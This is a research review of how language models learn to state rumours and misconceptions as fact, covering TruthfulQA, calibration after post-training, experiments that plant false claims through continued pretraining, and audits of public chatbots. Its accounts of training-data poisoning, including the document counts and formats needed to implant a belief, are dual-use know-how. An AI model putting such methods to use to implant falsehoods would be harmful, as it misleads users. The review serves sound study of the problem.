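Researchers first measured this kind of copying using long-popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text. It contains 817 questions that some people get wrong. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

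The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This is expected from the mathematics, because a larger model can match the frequency of a superstition more closely. Imitation is a likelier explanation than an artefact of how the questions were chosen. Lin and colleagues had discarded many draft questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the remaining ones might have confused large models for some other reason, but larger models did better on questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions.

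The trend has since ended. In early 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, reported that larger models now seemed to do better, even without post-training, and that the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. One possible reason is that large models learn to recognise the sort of question that a debunking article answers. If so, the improvement may not extend to new rumours, because nobody has written those articles yet.

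TruthfulQA scores should also be interpreted with care. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The creators responded with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong one. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, could still tell right answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time using only six surface features, chiefly the number of negations. Since the questions are about misconceptions, "no" is often correct. A model that habitually contradicts popular claims would therefore do well on TruthfulQA but badly on breaking news, where most of the resolved rumours in Zubiaga and colleagues' data were true.

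### Post-training can help or hurt

Post-training with rewards instead aims to raise the model's average reward. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, that average is Σ pᵢrᵢ, which is highest when the model gives all its probability to the best-rewarded answer. Developers usually limit this shift by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Even so, raters who favour hedging could make the 6% hedge in the example the usual answer, while raters who favour confidence could push the 90% assertion towards 100%.

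The evidence is mixed on whether post-training makes models more truthful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and post-training with human feedback brought large gains. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested other models on the older multiple-choice format of TruthfulQA and found that accuracy fell by 25% on average after post-training. The GPT-4 report also shows that post-training made the model's calibration on exam questions significantly worse.

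Other studies also find that post-training harms calibration, at least when researchers measure it from the model's own probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were no longer reliably calibrated, and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after instruction tuning regardless of the dataset used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of this to the conversational format, because post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that most benchmarks reward guessing over "I don't know".

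Better answers about old misconceptions can thus go together with worse calibration. For rumours, good scores on TruthfulQA are not much reassurance.

### How far the comparison with people goes

People also tend to believe what they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment, in 1977, students rated how true 60 statements seemed in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to repeated statements, whether true or false. *CogBias* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 61 studies that found a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), and notes that repetition increases belief even in statements that contradict what people know. It compares this to language models expressing confidence in false claims that appeared often in their training data.

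Repetition can lead people to believe a claim, and language models to state it as fact, even without evidence. Having learned the correct information only partly prevents this.

Comparing the model to people is misleading about the cause. The usual explanation for the human effect is that people process a familiar statement more easily (fluency) and mistake that ease for truth. A model in pretraining isn't making a comparable mistake, since reproducing the frequencies in its training text is the best solution to its task. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. The model's best answer depends on the claim's share among its rivals, so doubling the assertions, hedges and corrections together leaves it at 90%. Fluency depends on how familiar the claim itself is, and a correction that repeats the claim could add to that. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023)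 notes that the human effect also weakens as the gap between exposure and rating grows, while a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again.

Some tests of the illusory truth effect in language models put the repetition in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models a simulated social media feed in which one statement appeared five times, then asked for truth ratings from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating by about one point in Gemma-3-4b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had no significant effect in GPT-5-nano. It raised Qwen's ratings of importance even more than its ratings of truth, so Qwen's response wasn't specific to truth.

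These results are relevant to retrieval, where a chatbot may read the same claim on several pages at once, and they suggest that models differ in how they respond to repetition. They can't show what repetition does in pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer because it used continual pretraining on false versions of general-knowledge facts, some from the same question set as the human studies.

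## What happens in experiments when models are trained on such claims?

In the closest test so far, Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining a small model on Facebook posts about arson in Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Many of its answers about the fires then included claims of arson arrests. Other researchers have trained models on false trivia, invented news, popular tweets and government-scripted newspaper articles. None of these experiments trained a model on a claim that was still unresolved and then scored its confidence once the facts were known, so applying their results to real rumours requires some inference.

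### Posts about arson in the bushfires

On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales said they had taken legal action against 183 people over bushfire-related offences since early November. Some had received only cautions, and 24 faced charges of deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts that month claimed instead that "183 arsonists were arrested". A state inquiry later found that people had lit only 11 of 11,744 fires intending to cause a bushfire, according to *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022).

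The posts don't quite fit the definition of a rumour used here, because the police release they distorted already gave the correct figures. But they are real posts about a disputed event, whereas the other experiments that planted specific false claims used invented ones.

Tian and Rizoiu compared three kinds of training text: 100 passages from the misleading posts, corrected versions of the same passages, and neutral text in the same positions. The passages made up under 2% of each 256,000-token training run, and the background text was the same for all three groups. The researchers trained the model three times on each kind of text, changing the random seed each time. They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but identify it in the appendices as Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

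Each trained model then answered 12 requests, such as for summaries, opinions and briefings. None of the requests supplied the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. Models trained on the misleading posts said there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers (42%), compared with 3 of 36 (8%) after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 (3%) after training on neutral text. Before the extra training, the model never made the claim. Two blinded annotators agreed on every arrest label.

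Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to requests that did not mention arson. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers.

The 36 answers come from only three training runs, which varied widely (5, 2 and 8 assertions out of 12), so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent answers would be. Still, the model trained on the misleading posts asserted the claim most often with every seed, which would happen about one time in 27 if the posts made no difference. The effect of the amount of false text is less clear. In a single run with a quarter as many misleading passages, the model made the claim in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 in the matching full-sized run.

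### The story and the number

Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people for arson, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the assertions.

The posts had changed both the number of people and what had happened to them. To separate the effects of these changes, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that combined either number (24 or 183) with either wording (charges over deliberately lit fires, or arrests for arson). They again used three seeds, and gave each model four requests.

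| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged (correct) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Neutral text | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Models learned the arrest claim from the wording, whichever number came with it, and never from the number alone. They also learned it in place of the correct account. Models that had read about charges described people as charged in at least half of their answers, while models that had read about arrests never did. Even after training on the correct passages, only one answer in 12 gave the full account correctly.

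The test counts even small inaccuracies as false. Police often arrest the people they charge, so "24 people were arrested for arson" is much closer to the truth than "183 arsonists were arrested". But rumours about crimes often change someone's legal status slightly, for instance by calling a man a suspect when police have only questioned him. If the result holds more generally, a model could learn the wrong legal status even from reports whose numbers are right.

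When asked directly how many people faced charges over deliberately lit fires, models trained on the misleading posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at step 252 of training, but in only 3 of 48 at step 1,000. By then, most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, and no model in any group gave the correct number, 24.

Tian and Rizoiu then used each reply in a simple decision, checking whether the reported number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is below both. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 as the number 183 appeared less often in the replies. The posts don't explain that rise, because errors rose even more after neutral training, from 55 to 68. The gap between the two groups, which is a better measure of the posts' effect, narrowed slightly from 23 to 18.

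Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models retained the story but not the number. This is a fair description, since the trained models rarely answered 183 when asked for a count but often mentioned arrests when asked for an account of the fires. The two results come from different questions, so they don't show how quickly the models would lose the number or the story with further training.

### How the balance of true and false text matters

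The bushfire models were trained on either misleading passages or corrected ones. Real training data contains both, and Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka varied the mixture in *Layer of Truth*, revised in February 2026. They paired each of 52 settled facts (such as that hockey players hit a puck) with a plausible falsehood (that they hit a ball). They wrote both versions in formats such as news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, then trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on these texts.

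When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which does not fit the results for the 50% mixture.)

The share of ambiguous answers stayed roughly level, typically between 25% and 35%, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones. If we assume that ambiguous answers were always 30% of the total and exclude them, the false version made up about 10%, 43% and 79–91% of the remaining answers. These shares are close to the mixtures in the training text, as we would expect if the models were learning how often each version appeared there.

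The 50% mixture is the most interesting case for calibration. Someone who read two opposite claims equally often and knew nothing else should be unsure, yet the models were no more likely to give an ambiguous answer than before. This result calls for caution because "ambiguous" covered any output that matched neither answer, including garbled ones, making it a poor measure of doubt. The training texts also never expressed doubt, so the models had no hedged wording to copy, whereas real web text about a rumour usually has some.

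Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern with false capital cities. Their training text contained 465 true sentences about each capital, to which they added between 100 and 1,000 false ones. They measured each model's preference on a scale from 0 (the true capital) to 1 (the false one):

| False sentences added | False share of sentences about that capital | Preference, 0.5-billion-parameter model | Preference, 1.5-billion-parameter model |
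|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.17 | not tested |
| 500 | 52% | between the values above and below | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The models' preference for the false capital, which isn't a true probability, rose roughly in line with the share of false sentences. The change was much sharper when a test recorded only which capital ranked higher: both models ranked the false capital first in 55% of cases after 500 false sentences and in every case after 1,000.

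### Invented news is easier to implant than false trivia

In both of those studies, the false text contradicted facts the models had already learned. A rumour about a new event contradicts less of what a model has learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 false claims that ranged from absurd to plausible. One was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and another was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Claims of the second kind concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them.

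For each claim, researchers generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on the mix. The trained models firmly adopted most of the claims and usually kept to them, even when told in a prompt that they had just learned something false or when another model argued against the claims for four turns. They were most likely to abandon the absurd claims.

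Slocum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a smaller model's internal activity. It could not tell any of the invented news from the truth, though it caught most of the other implanted falsehoods.

When asked about these recent events, the original model declined to answer about half the time, on the grounds that they fell after its training data. After training on the false documents, it declined only 20% of the time. This drop suggests that one-sided text about a new event can make a model more likely to answer questions about it. The answers themselves call for some caution, because the true events were surprising and the original model already tended to favour the false versions when it did answer.

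Belief in a claim typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as using new ones. Documents with details that did not fit the story were less effective, which agrees with Krestnikov's finding that consistent errors compete better with the truth than random errors do.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many copies of a rumour would affect a commercial model. The false documents made up half of the training text in this experiment, far more than any single rumour would in pretraining. Tian and Rizoiu saw an effect with just 100 passages, but in a much smaller model and in fewer than half of its answers.

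Slocum and colleagues also tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones took up the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones, so the bushfire model's small size is not a good reason to dismiss the result. A larger model might well know more about the fires beforehand, but that advantage would mostly disappear for a new event.

### A false answer does not always lead to a wrong decision

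A model can give a false answer to a direct question and still avoid relying on it elsewhere. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game around the false capitals. A player has to pick a given country's capital from eight cities on a game board. The player's only information is the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. The player always picks the city that best fits the answers, so any change in its choices must come from the model.

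After training on 1,000 false sentences per capital, eight models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of direct tests. But the false capital won only 3–21% of the games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than in models trained on the same number of true sentences.

The rules of the game explain part of the difference, because the sets of questions are designed so that the false capital beats the true one only if several answers favour it. But the difference also appears in single questions. On questions where the true and false capitals had opposite answers, the smallest model gave the false capital's answer 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true sentences.

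Training on false claims also caused mistakes that were not obviously related to the false capital. In all eight models, the player picked the right city less often, by 3 to 26 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, but the false capital accounted for only 10 of those 26 points. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall fit may be a third city.

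Conversely, some models passed the direct test but made worse decisions. After training on 500 false sentences, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the model's choice switched from the correct one to the false capital, compared with about three expected from chance differences between truthfully trained models. In these cases, the model's preference for the true capital had shrunk almost to zero.

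In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, false claims spread easily to other tasks. A model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher figure when it wrote software for an oven, and the claim also affected its estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. The variety of the training text probably explains much of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu wrote their false sentences from five templates, whereas Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of document. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of a single description instead, the models were just as likely to answer direct questions falsely but less likely to apply the claim to related problems.

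Retweets of a viral rumour repeat one wording, while articles, arguments and jokes put the claim in many different settings. If the laboratory results carry over, the more varied text would do more than the retweets to affect a model's answers to other questions. No one seems to have tested this with a real rumour.

General benchmarks may not reveal the damage. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Tian and Rizoiu's model scored only 0.3 points lower after training on a false capital than after training on the true one. In *Layer of Truth*, scores on TruthfulQA also stayed largely stable, but the models became much worse at a test of common sense.

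### Corrections as training text

Corrections could help by replacing the false claim during training, or by later repairing a model that has already learned it.

Training on the corrected Facebook posts nearly eliminated the arrest claim but did not teach models how many people had been charged. They gave a wrong count in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as after training on the misleading posts (17 of 36). After neutral text they did so in only 2 of 36, mainly because they seldom gave a count at all. One typical answer said that police had charged 14 people. The corrections apparently made models more likely to give a specific figure without making them much more accurate, which is a calibration failure even though the training text was accurate.

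Tian and Rizoiu compared two ways to repair models that had learned false capital cities. Continued training on text that left out the affected countries did not make the false answers fade. In one set of runs, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, and other models also kept most of their false answers. Training on true statements about the same countries restored the correct answers almost completely.

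Post-training does not reliably remove what a model has learned from planted text either. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of planted text and found that the effects of three persisted through post-training.

Correcting the models' answers sometimes left other problems in place. In one version of the experiment, false sentences replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the player in the guessing game was right only 11% of the time, slightly worse than picking a city at random. Models that had never seen the false sentences scored 88% after the same correction.

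This result does not show that the models kept believing the falsehood. They had done well in the game before the correction, and afterwards the player rarely chose the false capital. The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random, as though the second round of training had broken their ability to answer that type of question. It is unclear why this happened only to models that had earlier been trained on false claims. The finding comes from one small model and three runs.

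The outcome was much better when the false sentences had appeared alongside true ones. Correction then returned the true capital to first place in 99% of comparisons, and game accuracy fell only from 89% to 83%. But the models still preferred the truth less strongly than models without false training did, with a margin of about 5 on a logarithmic scale compared with 13 to 17. So a model could give the right answer, yet less false text would be needed to change it back to the wrong one.

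The way developers train a model determines which version is closer to a real rumour. Ordinary pretraining mixes false reports and corrections from the same year. But a developer who updates a model every week could easily train it on the reports that Khamenei's wife had died and only later on the denial. That sequence looks more like the version in which correction had side effects.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that developers deliberately train models on false claims that fact-checkers have already examined, with each claim labelled as false and paired with the correct information. These pairs would make up 5–10% of the text in a later round of training. The hope is that models will learn patterns typical of false claims and not just the individual examples. That might help with rumours that resemble old ones, but it could also teach models to reject rumours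 that turn out to be true. The method also can't include claims that are still unresolved, because they have no correction yet.

A correction can also go in the prompt. Tian and Rizoiu gave the misled bushfire models an accurate description of the legal categories along with the question, and the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers, though three still gave a wrong number of people charged. This suggests that retrieval can override a false claim from training when it finds a reliable correction, but the model would presumably repeat the claim without the extra text.

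### Popular posts and scripted news

The experiments above changed what the training text claimed, whereas Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, looked at the text's popularity. From a million public Twitter posts, they picked short ones with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, and called these "junk". The comparison posts were long and had no engagement. They trained four models on equal amounts of each and then repeated a short round of post-training.

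Training on popular posts made the models worse at several tasks. As the posts' share of the training data rose from zero to 100%, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on difficult school science questions fell from 72% to 57%, and its accuracy at finding common words in a long text fell from 84% to 52%. The models often skipped the reasoning that the science questions required. They also became more likely to follow harmful instructions. More post-training only partly restored performance, and the model remained 17 points below its original level on the science questions.

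Since the junk posts were both short and popular, Xing and colleagues also tested the two features separately. Popularity alone lowered accuracy on the science questions by 17 points and shortness alone by 10, but shortness had the larger effect on the long-text tasks. It isn't obvious what popular posts have in common that would lower accuracy.

The study did not measure whether the models came to believe rumours, or whether their confidence matched their accuracy. A second definition of junk was closer to rumours because it included conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims. But it also included clickbait and other attention-seeking styles, and training on this junk generally had smaller and less consistent effects. The study is mainly relevant to the design of experiments on rumours. If viral posts make a model reason less carefully whatever they claim, a fair experiment has to compare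 viral rumours with equally viral true posts. Otherwise, researchers might attribute damage caused by the style to the rumours.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition organised by a government. China's Publicity Department writes scripts that many newspapers then publish as articles. The researchers found that 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open collection of training text shared long passages with scripted articles or with text from a state-backed news app. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so most of the text had been copied elsewhere.

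In one experiment, researchers further pretrained Llama 2 13B on one of three sources: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked political questions in Chinese and compared the answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted articles answered no and described China as a "people's democracy".

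The other two sources also made the answers more favourable, though less so, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general. The comparison with other state-controlled news is more informative because it covers roughly the same events. It suggests that something about the scripts themselves mattered, but it doesn't show how much was due to their slant and how much to their repetition across many newspapers. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website, adds that the effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

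Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were, not whether they presented unconfirmed claims as fact. A scripted article may flatter the government and still be accurate. But if coordinated text can change the tone of a model's answers about leaders and institutions, it could plausibly also affect the model's descriptions of events that the government disputes. Testing this would require training a model on coordinated reports of specific unconfirmed claims and counting how many appear as fact in its answers.

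### What each experiment covered

| Study | Trained on | Measured | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | Real misleading posts, corrected versions or neutral text | Assertion rate and reported numbers | Other families of claims, larger models, stated confidence |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | Sentences naming true or false capitals | Preference between two capitals, and choices in a game | Claims about events, and claims without a known answer |
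| *Layer of Truth* | Mixtures of true and false versions of 52 settled facts | Correct, false and ambiguous answers | Hedged text, open claims, calibration |
| Slocum and colleagues | Generated documents supporting 24 false claims | Direct answers, use in other tasks, resistance to challenge | Real rumours, text from people who disagree, calibration |
| Xing and colleagues | Short popular posts or long unpopular ones | Reasoning, long-text tasks, safety, personality | Belief in rumours, calibration |
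| Waight and colleagues | Scripted news, other state-controlled news or web text | How favourable answers were to China's government | Whether models state unconfirmed claims as fact |

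## Do public chatbots state unconfirmed claims as fact?

Public chatbots sometimes state unconfirmed claims as fact, but they challenge false claims more often than they repeat them, at least after fact-checkers have refuted those claims. Outsiders seldom know what text developers trained these chatbots on, and most chatbots now search the web before answering questions about the news. Audits also test chatbots almost entirely on claims already known to be false, so they are a poor guide to how chatbots treat unresolved claims.

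### How often chatbots challenge known falsehoods

The most detailed recent audit is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR, an American broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and sells reliability ratings of news sources. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("Did this happen?") and a leading question that assumed the claim was true ("Why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

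NPR then checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, whether it analysed the claim accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It counted an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and the rest as muddled. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of the 180 answers failed to challenge the claim at all, which implies that roughly 30 were muddled.

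When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did not mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph. Answers like this are hard to score because a count of unattributed assertions might miss them, even though the false attribution in this case made the claim look more credible.

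Ordinary search results did worse than the chatbots. On 18 of 120 first pages, the only relevant links repeated the false claim. The AI summaries above search results failed even more often, though they debunked a majority of the claims. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right, whereas Bing's appeared for fewer than half and was mostly wrong. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers counted as failures had given users useful context. The first objection is fair if the goal is to estimate how often users encounter falsehoods, which NPR did not measure.

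Full Fact reported in August 2026 that several models gave misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes, both before and after the charity had published its fact-checks. In a separate test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive civic questions, but some chatbots presented outdated facts as current.

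### Why NewsGuard's 2025 results were worse

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they gained web search.

The share of debunks therefore rose too, from 51% to 65%. If we leave out the refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so about half of the reported increase may reflect chatbots answering questions they used to decline. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) uses a broader "fail rate" that also counts non-responses. By that measure the chatbots improved, because the fail rate fell from 49% to 35%.

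Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the claim. Debunking a demonstrably false claim is more useful than refusing to answer. When a rumour is still unresolved, declining to confirm it may be the best response, and a chatbot that always answers can easily be overconfident.

The two audits also differed in other ways:

| | NewsGuard, August 2025 | NPR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | False claims spreading that month | False narratives up to about seven months old |
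| Prompts | Innocent, leading and malign | Neutral and leading |
| Chatbots | Ten | Six |
| Answers that debunked the claim | 65% | About 75% |
| Other answers | 35% repeated the claim | 7% failed completely, and the rest were muddled |

The malign prompts imitate someone who wants help spreading a falsehood. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them as realistic, and they may be, but a chatbot's compliance with such a request does not show that it treats the claim as fact.

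Results also depend on which chatbots are tested. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists NewsGuard's 2025 rates for individual chatbots, which ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Five of the six chatbots that NPR later tested are on that list, and their average rate there was 29%. All the listed rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from 30 prompts, and a difference of two or three answers between chatbots means little.

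The age of the claims probably contributed too. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, and warns that repeating an audit weeks later may give different results because chatbots will have found new debunks to cite. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, which could explain part of the gap. A rumour a few hours old has no fact-check, so the 76% figure is probably the better guide to how chatbots handle one.

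Newer models may account for some of the difference, but these two audits can't show how much. The fail rate NewsGuard measured fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, then rose to 35% in August. In July, chatbots debunked 75% of the claims, the same share that NPR found a year later.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that top chatbots repeated false narratives 20% of the time and that a model with NewsGuard's guardrails never did. NPR staff scored the answers themselves, which reduces this concern, but NewsGuard chose the narratives and wrote the fact-checks used for scoring.

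Neither audit included true claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would have received a perfect score, a weakness similar to TruthfulQA's.

### Mistakes during breaking news

In early March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and someone posted a video of it on X with a caption that gave the location as Tel Aviv. When users asked Grok, X's chatbot, about the video, it replied that the footage showed firefighters at a building in Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Grok also stated firmly that a real photo of the fire was AI-generated.

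Grok had similar trouble in an earlier war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the conflict in June 2025 and found that Grok's attempts to verify claims were inaccurate and contradicted one another.

Established news outlets can also mislead chatbots. During the same conflict, Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au carried a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline, Cargolux, said its tracking data showed that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. According to NewsGuard, the story still filled search results, and chatbots presented it as fact. As with the false report about Khamenei's wife, a preference for well-known sources would not have helped.

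An AI answer can include a false claim that hasn't gone viral. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summary falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* credits the website Futurism with first reporting the error. The AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page notes that the summary cited a fake news page and an unrelated ABC report. The claim was a planted hoax rather than a widely repeated rumour, so a single false page may have been enough to produce the error.

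### Did the claim come from training or from a search?

A chatbot may repeat a rumour from its training or from a page it has just retrieved. Tian and Rizoiu also distinguish between these two sources. The user can also supply the claim, as in a leading question or the caption on the Glasgow video. A developer can block an unreliable page without retraining the model, but the chatbot may still repeat a claim it learned in training whenever its search finds nothing better.

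NPR's audit can't separate the effects of training from those of retrieval because all six chatbots had web access. In one case, though, the chatbots' correct answers most likely came from search. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked in July why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise. The attack was probably too recent for any of the models to have learned about it in training.

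Citations are also weak evidence of where a chatbot got a claim. Claude's failed answers in NPR's test cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, which suggests that those pages influenced the failures. But a chatbot can write a sentence from its training data and attach a page that doesn't support it. NPR mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

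A better test is to ask models the same questions with and without search. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes such a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models chose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Researchers scored them with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights each rating equally. Without search, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the six ratings were equally common. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's very little.

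When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. This is unsurprising, since the summaries presumably often revealed the rating. As with the correction that Tian and Rizoiu put in the prompt, the result suggests that models can use a reliable verdict when they have one, but an open rumour has no verdict to retrieve.

Researchers can also isolate the effect of retrieval by inventing claims. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) made up 56 claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, and checked ChatGPT's answers before putting pages about the claims online. Since the claims were new, any later change in the answers was unlikely to come from training.

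Isolating the effect of training is harder for outsiders. They would need two versions of a model that differ only in their training text, as in the bushfire experiment, and developers of public chatbots don't release such pairs. The closest audit evidence is an exploratory analysis by Wack and colleagues, which suggests that models do better on a false claim once fact-checks of it have entered their training data. The other audits mainly measure the whole product's behavior, including that of its search engine.

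### How models misread what they retrieve

Even accurate pages can lead a model to a false or overconfident answer. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 forecasting questions about 2025 events that happened after the models' training data ended. The models answered each question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was written.

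One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and political obstacles. After reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", it answered yes with 65% confidence, and was wrong. The headlines described only a possibility, but the model apparently gave them more weight than the time a government needs to act. Karkar and Chopra call this "rumour overweighting" and give examples of it, but they don't count how often it happened.

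In their results, news did not always lower accuracy. Averaged over the four models, accuracy with news rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions and from 52% to 59% on sport, but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. On geopolitics, the category closest to contested events, it fell from 85% to 80%. Across all six categories it barely changed, from 64% to 62%. Each category had only 25 questions, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

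A model can also draw an unsupported conclusion from posts that are individually true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) includes a test based on the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Eight posts described the shooting, the release of surveillance footage, the media's growing attention to Brown's character and complaints of bias. Their order implied a police smear campaign, which the posts did not establish. Models often accepted such conclusions across several contested events, and explicitly asking some of them to reason through the evidence did not prevent it.

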